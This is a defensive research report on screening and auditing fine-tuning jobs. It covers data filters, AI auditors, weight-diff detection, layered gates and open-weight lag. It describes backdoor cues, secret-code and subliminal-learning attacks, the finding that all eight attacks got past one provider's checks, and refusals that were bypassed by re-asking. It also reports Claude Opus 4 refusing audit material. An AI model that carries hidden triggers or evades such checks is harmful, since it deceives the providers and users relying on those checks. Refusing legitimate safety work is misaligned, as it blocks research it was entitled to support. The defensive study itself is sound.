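Newer screening methods estimate what an example would do to the model, so they can catch a harmful example even when its wording looks harmless. GradShield, which Hu and colleagues propose, starts with a measure of safety, S. S is the score the model gives to "I" (as in "I cannot") as the first word of its answer to a harmful request, minus the score it gives to "Sure".

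The method then uses gradients, which describe how a quantity changes as the model's parameters change. Training on an example x moves the parameters a small step in the direction −∇L(x), where L is the model's error on that example. This changes S by about −∇L(x) · ∇S times the step size. If ∇L(x) · ∇S is large and positive, training on the example lowers S and makes the model less safe, so GradShield marks the example for removal.

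GradShield uses the whole file to decide how many examples to remove. It checks whether the examples' scores fit one bell curve or two, and if two fit much better, it treats the higher-scoring group as harmful. In the two tests above, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to 1%, lower than with either classifier. When 90% of a file was harmful, compliance was still 25% after two rounds of removal. Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, so it adds about 25% to the time of a four-epoch job.

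The provider does this only if a first fine-tuned model fails a safety test, so most honest customers wouldn't have to wait. But a model with a backdoor or a secret code can pass the test, and Hu and colleagues don't claim to defend against either attack. GradShield also scores each example separately, so it could miss harm that comes only from examples in combination.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made a similar method fast enough for very large datasets. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of unsafe answers, and saved time by calculating gradients only for the last four blocks of the model. Eight H100 chips processed 939,343 examples in about an hour. Removing the worst-scoring 20% of a public dataset before training reduced the success of an automated jailbreak by up to 22%, and the models mostly kept their abilities.

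They also tested whether the scores could distinguish the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment from similar secure code. In pairs containing one example of each, the insecure code scored higher 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model but only 60.4% with a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned, which a provider wouldn't have before training.

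Researchers disagree about how well such scores work. Guo and colleagues found them no better than random selection, but trained on only 100 examples at a time, while Reddy and colleagues filtered almost a million. Both results may therefore be right for their own setting. Most customers' files are closer in size to the sets Guo and colleagues used.

Removing a fifth of a public dataset does little harm, but the hospital would lose 1,000 letters. The reasons for removing them would also be hard to explain. The examples that Reddy and colleagues removed included arithmetic problems told as stories and records of software tools that had failed.

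### Honest customers turned away

Customers already complain that providers reject harmless files without saying why. One customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, had run the data through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very strict setting, which flagged nothing. OpenAI had accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. Another customer, in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, asks whether OpenAI applies a hidden threshold to the whole file. A third, in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, reports that OpenAI blocked data it had accepted in earlier jobs.

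Microsoft's customers have had similar trouble. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) reports that Microsoft rejected a file for violence, without identifying the lines, even after Cohen had removed everything that OpenAI's tool flagged. The data included scenes from films and television. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, Lin (2025) reports resubmitting images that had passed a month earlier and having most of them classified as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

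The hardest case is a customer who needs harmful text for a good purpose. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) describes building a classifier and having Microsoft's check flag 70 of the training examples as violent. Removing them would have defeated the classifier's purpose. Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organization to change the filters on its finished models, but this permission didn't apply to the training check. According to Hassan K, Microsoft said at a conference that customers who need to disable checks can contact its support team. Providers should probably limit such exceptions to customers they have vetted.

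These are complaints from people who had a problem, and outsiders can't confirm that their files were harmless. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes a false positive rate. Even a low rate could affect many people, because malicious jobs are presumably rare. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, and a check catches 90% of malicious jobs but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, about 96% of the jobs it flags will be harmless.

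A fuller explanation would also help attackers, so a provider could give the exact lines only to customers who have passed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, or have a person review disputed files.

### Inspection and promises of privacy

Human review of training data conflicts with some providers' privacy promises. AWS says customers' training data on Bedrock is "unavailable to the Amazon Bedrock service team" and to the companies whose models Amazon offers there. Anthropic therefore can't inspect the examples customers use to fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock. Microsoft likewise promises not to share customers' content with the developers of the models it hosts, so OpenAI shouldn't see what customers upload to Microsoft's service.

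These promises restrict people more than software. Microsoft's data check runs automatically in a private workspace for each customer. It doesn't store the training data, and Microsoft keeps only the final verdict on whether the customer may use the model. This protects the hospital's letters but makes mistakes harder to investigate. If the model later causes harm, Microsoft may have to ask the customer for the file, and a dishonest customer could supply a different one. Keeping a hash of each file would let Microsoft detect a substituted file without storing the letters.

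Some researchers avoid the conflict by designing defenses that don't need the customer's data. *Safety Anchor* (2026) assumes that the provider can't see that data and relies instead on a set of dangerous questions that the provider chooses. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) uses small disturbances during safety training to make the model harder to corrupt before any customer fine-tunes it. A provider that relied only on such defenses would keep its privacy promises, but it might never learn which customers had uploaded harmful files, and those customers could keep trying.

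## Can tests of the finished model catch what earlier checks missed?

Tests of the finished model sometimes catch what earlier checks missed. Once training has finished, the provider can question the model, which may reveal damage that nobody could have found in the uploaded file. But a fixed set of questions misses a model that misbehaves only when it receives a cue the customer chose. An AI auditor that studies the training data first does better. In the main published test, one such auditor caught 56% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models. Malicious jobs are presumably rare, so even with a 1% error rate on harmless models, most of its flags would be false alarms.

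### What OpenAI and Microsoft test before release

OpenAI blocks a fine-tuned model that fails its test in any of 13 categories of harm, including violence, hate, propaganda and sensitive data. The company doesn't publish the pass limits or the number of test questions. A model trained to write malicious software would most likely fail under "illicit", which OpenAI illustrates with a phrase like "how to shoplift".

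Microsoft simulates conversations with the finished model and looks for the same four kinds of harm it checks for in the uploaded file. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training. Microsoft's privacy terms still describe this test.

Both tests judge what the model does, whatever the customer intended, so they can also catch damage that an honest customer caused by accident.

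The scores depend partly on chance, though. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave 440 unsafe instructions to two small open-weight models fine-tuned on ordinary data. Asking the same model the same questions again gave different scores, and the scores of fine-tuned models varied more than those of the originals. Repeating the training with a different random seed also changed the scores. In the most extreme case, two training runs on the same data produced models that complied with 73% and 82% of the instructions.

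A provider whose limit fell inside such a range would pass or fail the same file by chance, and a customer who failed could train again. Averaging several tests of each model would reduce the noise, at extra cost, but a simple count would still treat all compliance alike. Fraser and colleagues describe two models that both complied with a request for hate speech, one with an essentially harmless answer and the other with highly toxic text.

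### Behavior that appears only on cue

Suppose the contractor trains the hospital's model to leave out drug warnings whenever a doctor's notes contain a certain four-word phrase. The model passes any test that doesn't include the phrase. The provider can't find the phrase by guessing, because even 10,000 common words make 10¹⁶ four-word sequences. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) concludes that no fixed set of tests can reliably uncover such behavior.

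*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, by Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini, reports that one model gave harmful answers to 84% of harmful requests when it received a particular standing instruction, and to 10% when it received an ordinary one. For another model, the rates were 31% and under 1%. A model corrupted through subliminal learning scored 4.3% on the standard test, where lower is better, slightly better than the original model's 5.3%.

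The researchers trained these models through OpenAI's own service in 2025, and all eight of their attacks got past its checks.

### An auditor that reads the data and questions the model

The customer's cue usually has to appear somewhere in the training data for the model to learn it. Egler and colleagues therefore gave an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, access to the data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent chose how to investigate each fine-tuning job and scored its risk from 0 to 10. The researchers didn't use the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

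The auditor had up to six tools. It could:

- read training examples one at a time;
- get a summary of the whole file, written by a smaller model;
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers;
- run a standard benchmark, the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had used;
- run a tailored version of that benchmark, with a cue from the training data added to each request;
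- write and run short programs, for example to encode and decode messages.

In one audit of a model fine-tuned on a secret code, the auditor worked out the code from three training examples and used it to send a harmful request to both the original and fine-tuned models. The original model could not interpret the request, but the fine-tuned one replied with harmful instructions in the same code. The auditor decoded the reply and rated the fine-tuned model as dangerous.

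The eight attacks included secret codes, backdoors, harmful behavior tied to a standing instruction, insecure code, subliminal learning, and a file in which only 1% of the examples were malicious. The individual examples looked harmless in every attack. The five harmless jobs used everyday instructions, general assistant answers, facts about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code for teaching. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of malicious models and 100 audits of harmless ones.

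The table shows the share of malicious audits that raised an alarm. The columns differ in how many false alarms the researchers allowed among the 100 harmless audits.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | One false alarm (1%) | Five false alarms (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
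| The same, plus the tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, the auditor with all its tools caught more than twice as many attacks as it did with the data alone, and almost three times as many as with the standard benchmark alone. The tailored benchmark helped most. Summaries of the whole file also helped with the attack in which 1% of the examples were malicious, because an auditor reading only a few examples would probably miss the malicious ones.

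These percentages are less exact than they look. The detection rate with all tools was 56.2% when the researchers allowed one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models and 6.2% when they allowed none, so a single audit accounts for the entire difference. That one false alarm is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the 100 audits covered only five models.

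Repeating the audit helped. In another version, ten auditors that could only read data and question the models each wrote a report, and an eleventh reviewed the reports and investigated further. This setup caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools.

### When a false alarm is partly true

Some of the "harmless" models had become less safe. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. The model trained on everyday instructions listed ways to destroy property when the auditor wrote the request in a simple code. The original model decoded the same request and refused.

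Such an alarm is false if the provider wants to know whether the customer is malicious, but it has some merit if the provider wants to know whether the model is safe to release. The provider could respond by adding safety training and testing the model again, without accusing anyone.

But a skilled auditor can get a harmful answer from even an ordinary model, so one such answer can't be enough to fail a model. The auditor also often gave the protein model a high score because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

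### Newer auditors and other methods

Claude Sonnet 4 is now old, and a current model would probably find more. Yoon and colleagues had five newer AI auditors read training files for signs of bad intent. The auditors reliably flagged several older attacks that OpenAI's moderation tool had missed completely, but mostly failed to flag the researchers' own ten-example attack. They saw only the training data, and an auditor that also questioned the finished model might have done better, because this attack makes a model comply without any secret cue.

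Another approach is to make the model describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of versions of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit. They then trained one small adapter that made those versions describe their habits when asked. A provider can attach the same adapter to a customer's model without reading the customer's data.

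They tested it on nine models trained to answer harmful requests in secret codes, a kind of attack the adapter wasn't trained on. Software condensed each model's descriptions into five guesses, and one of the five was right in 57.8% of runs. The method identified seven of the nine models at least once. Shenoy and colleagues don't report how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model, so the figure isn't comparable with the 56.2% above. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* found that the method's reliability varied across eight smaller models. It reported the hidden behavior every time for some models, never for others, and some of the time for the rest.

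A provider can also examine the change in the weights without asking the model anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, first train reference models, some to comply with harmful requests and others to refuse them or do ordinary tasks. Let μ_C be the average change in weights from the harmful training and μ_N the average from the other two kinds. For a customer's model, whose weights have changed by Δ, they find the numbers a and b, neither below zero, that give the best fit to

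Δ ≈ aμ_C + bμ_N.

The model's score is a / (a + b). A score near 1 means the change looks like harmful training, and a score near 0 means it looks like harmless training.

Across 760 models based on four open-weight originals, the score rose almost perfectly in step with the share of harmful examples in the training data. Models trained to refuse the same harmful requests scored much lower, so the method responds to what a model learned to do and not just to the topic. Between a harmful model and a harmless one, the method scored the harmful one higher 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the test.

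However, the harmful examples in these tests were openly harmful, and a good classifier might have caught them before training. A secret code or a backdoor may change the weights differently. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar limit. One way of comparing models before and after training greatly improved detection for models trained on synthetic documents, but barely helped for models trained on example conversations, which are what customers' files usually contain.

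*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares how likely the two models are to choose particular next words across a fixed list of tasks. The method doesn't need the training data or the weights, but it assumes that the tampered task is on the list. That may be reasonable for a hospital's letter-writing model, which has one known job, but much less so for a general assistant.

### Ten malicious jobs in 10,000

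Suppose a provider audits 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, 10 of which are malicious. At the rates Egler and colleagues measured with all tools, the audit would catch 56.2% of the malicious jobs, or about 6, and miss about 4. It would also flag 1% of the 9,990 harmless jobs, or about 100, so only about one in 19 flags would be correct.

| Method | Malicious jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
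|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 2 | 100 | 1 in 52 |
| Training data only | 2 | 100 | 1 in 44 |
| All tools | 6 | 100 | 1 in 19 |
| All tools, allowing 5% false alarms | 6 | 500 | 1 in 84 |

A flagged job is still about 50 times as likely to be malicious as an average one, which justifies reviewing the job more closely but not closing the customer's account.

The figure of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, since no provider has published the real number. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, more than a third of the flags would be right, but if only one were, fewer than 1 in 150 would be. The number of false alarms also grows with the total number of jobs. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models, and a 1% false positive rate means 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 jobs.

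### How vetting customers changes the sum

Suppose identity and know-your-customer checks turn away eight of the ten attackers and no honest customers. The audit then catches about one of the remaining two, so only about one malicious model gets through, compared with four without the checks. But the audit still flags about 100 harmless jobs, so the checks lower the share of flags that are right to only one in 90.

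A provider could instead use vetting to decide whom to audit. Suppose it rates 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs as higher risk, and these include eight of the ten malicious ones. Auditing only those 1,000 jobs would catch four or five attackers and wrongly flag about 10 honest customers, so almost a third of the flags would be correct. However, the provider would not audit the other two malicious jobs.

These results depend on how well the vetting identifies attackers, which nobody has measured. If it does no better than chance, the 1,000 audited jobs include only one malicious job on average. One flag in 19 is then correct, as before, and nine of the ten attackers avoid the audit.

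Vetting would do least against attackers who use a trusted customer's name. A thief with a hospital's API key, or an engineer misusing an employer's account, would be classed as low-risk. So would an honest hospital whose data someone had altered earlier. To catch these cases, a provider would have to audit at least a random sample of its most trusted customers' jobs.

### What an audit needs from the provider

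**Access to private data.** The auditor in the main study reads the customer's examples and may quote them in its report. For the hospital, the examples would be patients' letters.

Microsoft lets authorized employees read requests to its models that its monitoring system has flagged, if a manager approves. Employees in Europe review European customers' requests, and some customers have permission to opt out of human review. A provider could treat flagged training files the same way, but it would have to change what it promises customers. Methods that need only the model would not require that change, though they would give a reviewer less evidence.

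An audit that only read data and questioned the models took several minutes and cost about $1 in computing, while the researchers' fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. Benchmarks and summaries add to the audit's cost, and the version with ten auditors would presumably cost at least ten times as much. At $10 per job, auditing 10,000 jobs would cost $100,000, which a large provider could afford or pass on to customers. The audit would be expensive only relative to very small jobs, such as Yoon and colleagues' $1.70 attack.

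**People have to judge the flags.** If each of the 106 flags took two hours to review, one person would need more than five weeks. Some cases would also need a specialist, such as a Kashmiri reader or a biologist who can check statements about proteins. People and automated auditors can work well together. Anthropic reports that a person using an automated auditor identified three models that were overtly trying to sabotage its work, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But that test covered only five models, with no backlog of honest customers waiting for an answer.

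Human review also matters because attackers can try again. If a provider only blocks the flagged model, an attacker who makes three attempts, each with a 56% chance of detection, has an 82% chance of getting at least one model through. Closing the account at the first flag would prevent these retries, but without a review it would also shut out about 100 honest customers for every six attackers.

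## How much malicious fine-tuning could the gates prevent together?

Together, the gates could probably stop most careless attackers and a much smaller share of skilled ones. No provider is known to have published a test of all the gates in sequence, so any percentage would be a guess. The gates also prevent little when an attacker can download an open-weight model at least as capable as the hosted one, which is already the case for many of the models that customers can fine-tune.

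### Why failure rates don't multiply

Suppose each of three gates, used alone, would let through a third of attackers. Together they would let through more than a third of a third of a third, or one in 27, because attackers differ in skill, money and patience, and those who get past the first gate are mostly the ones who can get past the others. The one-in-27 figure would be right if attackers who had passed one gate were no more likely than others to pass the next.

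An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 attackers, 80 are careless and pass each gate with probability 0.2, and the other 20 are skilled and pass each with probability 0.9. The table shows how many remain, on average, after each of three gates.

| | Careless | Skilled | Total | Share of arrivals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| After the first gate | 16 | 18 | 34 | 34% |
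| After the second gate | 3.2 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 57% |
| After the third gate | 0.6 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 78% |

About 15 attackers get through, nearly all of them skilled. A provider that knew only the average pass rate of 0.34 would calculate 0.34³, or about 0.04, and expect about 4 to get through.

The last column could also mislead a provider. The three gates are equally good, but the third seems to fail 78% of the time because the first two have already stopped the easy cases. A provider that judged the third gate by that figure might drop it, and then 19 attackers would get through instead of 15.

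Multiplying the average pass rates can also overestimate how many attackers get through. Suppose half the attackers forge documents well but write clumsy training data, and the other half do the reverse. Each has a 90% chance of passing one gate and a 10% chance of passing the other. Multiplying the averages would give a prediction of 25 in 100 attackers passing both gates, but only 9 would. A second gate is therefore worth more if it tests a different skill from the first. However, a criminal group can hire both kinds of people, which would give it an 81% chance of passing both gates.

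One event can defeat several gates. A thief who steals a hospital's API key also benefits from the hospital's identity check and KYC record. If the hospital keeps its signing key on the same server as the API key, the thief can probably sign the data too.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes testing safeguards both individually and together, because safeguards that work alone can show weaknesses when combined. Fine-tuning experiments by Li and colleagues support this. Defenses designed for one stage of the process rarely worked against attacks on another. How well a defense worked also depended on the model, so a provider can't safely assume that a detection rate measured on one model will hold for another.

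### Each gate against each threat

The table gives a judgment of each gate, based on the evidence so far. "Leaves a record" means the gate doesn't stop the job but helps investigators afterward.

| Threat | Identity check | KYC rules | Proof of source and permission | Data screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Deters some, leaves a record | Blocks some | Leaves a record | Blocks open harm, misses much disguised harm |
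| Hijacked account | Blocks only if repeated for each job | May notice odd behavior | Blocks if the signing key is safe | Same as for a dishonest customer |
| Upstream tampering | No effect | Little effect | Blocks changes made after signing | Blocks some |
| Missing rights | Leaves a record | Little effect | Blocks most honest mistakes | Little effect |

The evidence for stopping dishonest customers is strongest for screening. A good classifier catches most openly harmful examples but misses many disguised ones. An audit of the finished model gives the provider another chance to catch an attack, and in the main published test it caught just over half. The evidence on KYC is discouraging, but it is indirect because it comes from businesses that sell shell companies and DNA. An identity check keeps out people the provider has already banned, as long as they use their own documents. A signature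 stops almost no dishonest customers, but makes it harder for them to deny later that the file was theirs.

Requiring a new selfie before each job or replacing keys often would hinder someone who has hijacked an account, and monitoring might detect the account's first fine-tuning job in a year. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these measures works for fine-tuning.

The evidence that signatures work is strongest for upstream tampering, where it comes from mathematics rather than a trial. Signatures don't protect against changes made before signing, but the record still helps the provider find and withdraw the affected models.

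Checking for missing rights is mostly paperwork. Asking for the data owner's license would catch careless customers. A customer willing to forge the license would probably get past a provider that didn't contact the owner, but the owner would at least know whom to sue.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to judge, because attackers who are deterred never apply and so don't appear in the provider's figures. Linking a training job to a person's passport gives them a reason to behave, but it does much less to deter someone using a borrowed passport.

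### Attackers can download a model instead

An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model on rented chips doesn't have to pass any of these gates. This is the most serious objection to them, and it becomes stronger as open-weight models become more capable.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best from a US company, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

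Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

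The lag in hacking ability may be longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the frontier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put GLM-5.3's predecessor and a DeepSeek model four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

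All these figures may overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train toward well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Amazon (2026) published results with a similar pattern when it released Ergo on 1 December. The table compares scores on DeepSWE, a common programming benchmark, with scores on programming tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training.

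| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed, current | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed, current | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous generation | 69.2 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous generation | 60.1 | 40.8 |

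Kimi and Ergo beat the current closed models on DeepSWE. On the private tasks, they fall well behind those models but still beat the previous generation. Mistral's Large 4 does worse than all the closed models on both tests.

For most fine-tuning services, though, it is more useful to compare downloadable models with the previous generation of hosted models than with the current one, because an attacker has to choose between downloadable models and the hosted ones that customers are allowed to fine-tune. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed which models each company let customers fine-tune. Anthropic and OpenAI offered only older models, while Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time.

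Microsoft now offers restricted fine-tuning of GPT-5. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5. Microsoft's restrictions may still keep attackers from some particular strength of GPT-5, but not from that general level of ability, because anyone has been able to download GLM-5.2 since June 2026. Google's newest tunable models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, may be closer to GLM-5.2 in ability.

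Someone who downloads a model may not even need to fine-tune it to get harmful help from it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused requests, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

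The hardware needed to use a large downloaded model might put off a lone amateur, at least for a while. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it, and more to train it. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. An attacker can also buy access to an "unrestricted" open-weight model that somebody else runs.

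The objection applies mainly to dishonest customers. Suppose an intruder wants a hospital's letter-writing model to leave out drug warnings. Downloading Kimi wouldn't help, because the hospital's doctors don't use the intruder's copy. The intruder has to corrupt the hospital's own model through the hospital's account or data. Open models also don't help a publisher whose articles a customer uploaded without permission. Signatures, repeated identity checks and audits remain useful against these threats however good open models become.

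### What a few months are worth

Gates can delay dishonest customers if a provider offers fine-tuning of a model stronger than any available to download. If open models lag four months behind, and the provider opens its newest model to fine-tuning on the day of release, its gates would provide about four months of protection before attackers could use an open model instead. Waiting four months to offer fine-tuning would leave the gates with almost no protection to add. Microsoft's fine-tuning service for GPT-5 became generally available about nine months after OpenAI released the model.

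Developers could get the same delay with less effort by not offering fine-tuning. Anthropic has never opened its strongest models to ordinary customers' training data, and OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning. Unlike withholding fine-tuning, gates on frontier models let honest customers customize a new model during those months, at some added risk.

The best evidence on the value of a delay comes from hacking, though it concerns access to a model rather than fine-tuning. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex cyberattacks by itself, and released it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after the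 announcement. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that restricted access works. The 10,000 figure counts vulnerabilities found, and fewer may have been repaired.

Finding flaws early is of limited use if the repairs reach people late. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. It did this for six Firefox releases. Organizations that install updates within days could benefit a lot from a five-month head start, but a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update might not benefit at all.

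A few months would probably help less against biological threats. Software companies can release a fix overnight, but developing a vaccine or changing how DNA suppliers screen orders usually takes far longer. AISI measured only hacking and warns against applying its estimate of the lag to other fields.

Open-weight developers can delay release too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The delay was short, and Z.ai can't recall the weights now that it has released them.

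### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

The open-weight problem would shrink if developers could build safeguards that fine-tuning didn't remove. But the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of open-weight models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, listed none with tamper-resistant safeguards.

Later releases haven't been more encouraging. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 include systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai can run the screening and monitoring on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out, so only the refusal training remains. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

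A more ambitious approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that fine-tuning has nothing to bring back. A developer can filter it out of the original training data or try to make the finished model "unlearn" it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a small fine-tuning dataset may restore what a model has unlearned, and that a model may infer the missing facts from related ones it still has.

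Filtering the original data should be harder to undo, because the attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. But knowledge of viruses also helps people design vaccines, and knowledge of software flaws helps people repair them, so removing all of it would make the model much less useful. A model can also combine harmless facts into something dangerous. The Forum says developers rely more on safeguards they apply after release, most of which someone with the weights can switch off.

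### The burden on honest customers

Each gate rejects some honest people. Suppose four gates each wrongly reject 2% of honest customers. If the rejections are unrelated, about 8% of honest customers will fail at least one gate. If the same people fail every time, only 2% will, but those people will have no way to customize the model. The second case is probably more realistic for customers who lack documents. Someone without a passport can't pass the identity check and will also struggle to register a company or get a certificate for signing data.

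OpenAI accepts only physical, unexpired government IDs. That could exclude a refugee with an expired passport, or a developer whose only ID is a digital license. It is unclear how many people this affects. People who do have accepted documents still give up some privacy by submitting them.

Vetting tends to favor large, established companies over small firms and independent researchers. An independent researcher can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers of cyber access, however good their record. Requirements such as a year-old business registration are a sensible guard against shell companies, but they can also exclude legitimate new firms, which look similar on paper. Unlike a two-person firm, a large company can also spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over many jobs.

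According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control advanced cyber-defense tools, and that small security teams and open-source developers should have them too. This argument helps Z.ai sell itself as the alternative to those companies, but these smaller teams and developers really are being excluded.

Requiring proof of permission could be unfair in a similar way. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The broadcaster may have clearer permission for its data than many large companies have for theirs, but it might fail the check if a provider accepted only certificates from a short list of authorities.

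A provider could reduce much of this burden by keeping the strictest checks only for models that have no comparable open model. Demanding a passport from someone who wants to tune a small, old model prevents very little malicious use, because a dishonest customer can download something better. The provider should still protect every account against theft and test every finished model, since honest customers can damage safeguards by accident. It could also have a person review other evidence, such as a letter from a university, when a customer fails a strict check.

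### The figures that are missing

Three numbers would help outsiders judge the gates, and providers don't appear to publish any of them for fine-tuning:

- **Jobs refused**, with the share that a human reviewer later allowed. This would show how many honest customers the gates turn away.
- **Accounts removed** for malicious fine-tuning. This would show how often monitoring catches someone who has already passed the earlier checks.
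- **Malicious jobs found later**, after the provider had trained and released the model. This is the most direct evidence of how the gates fail.

Companies can publish such counts when they want to, as Anthropic did for the fraudulent accounts that copied Claude's answers.

More general promises about safety don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, it is hard to say how many missed jobs would be too many. The companies may have improved their policies since.

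Even the three missing numbers would leave out attacks that nobody ever discovers. A provider could estimate these by running two gates on every job and comparing the results, much as biologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and releasing some fish and then fishing again. In the invented example, each gate would flag 66 of the 100 attackers, and both would flag about 51 of the same ones. The standard formula gives 66 × 66 ÷ 51.4, or about 85 attackers. This is about 15 too low because the formula assumes the two gates fail independently, but skilled attackers tend to get past both.
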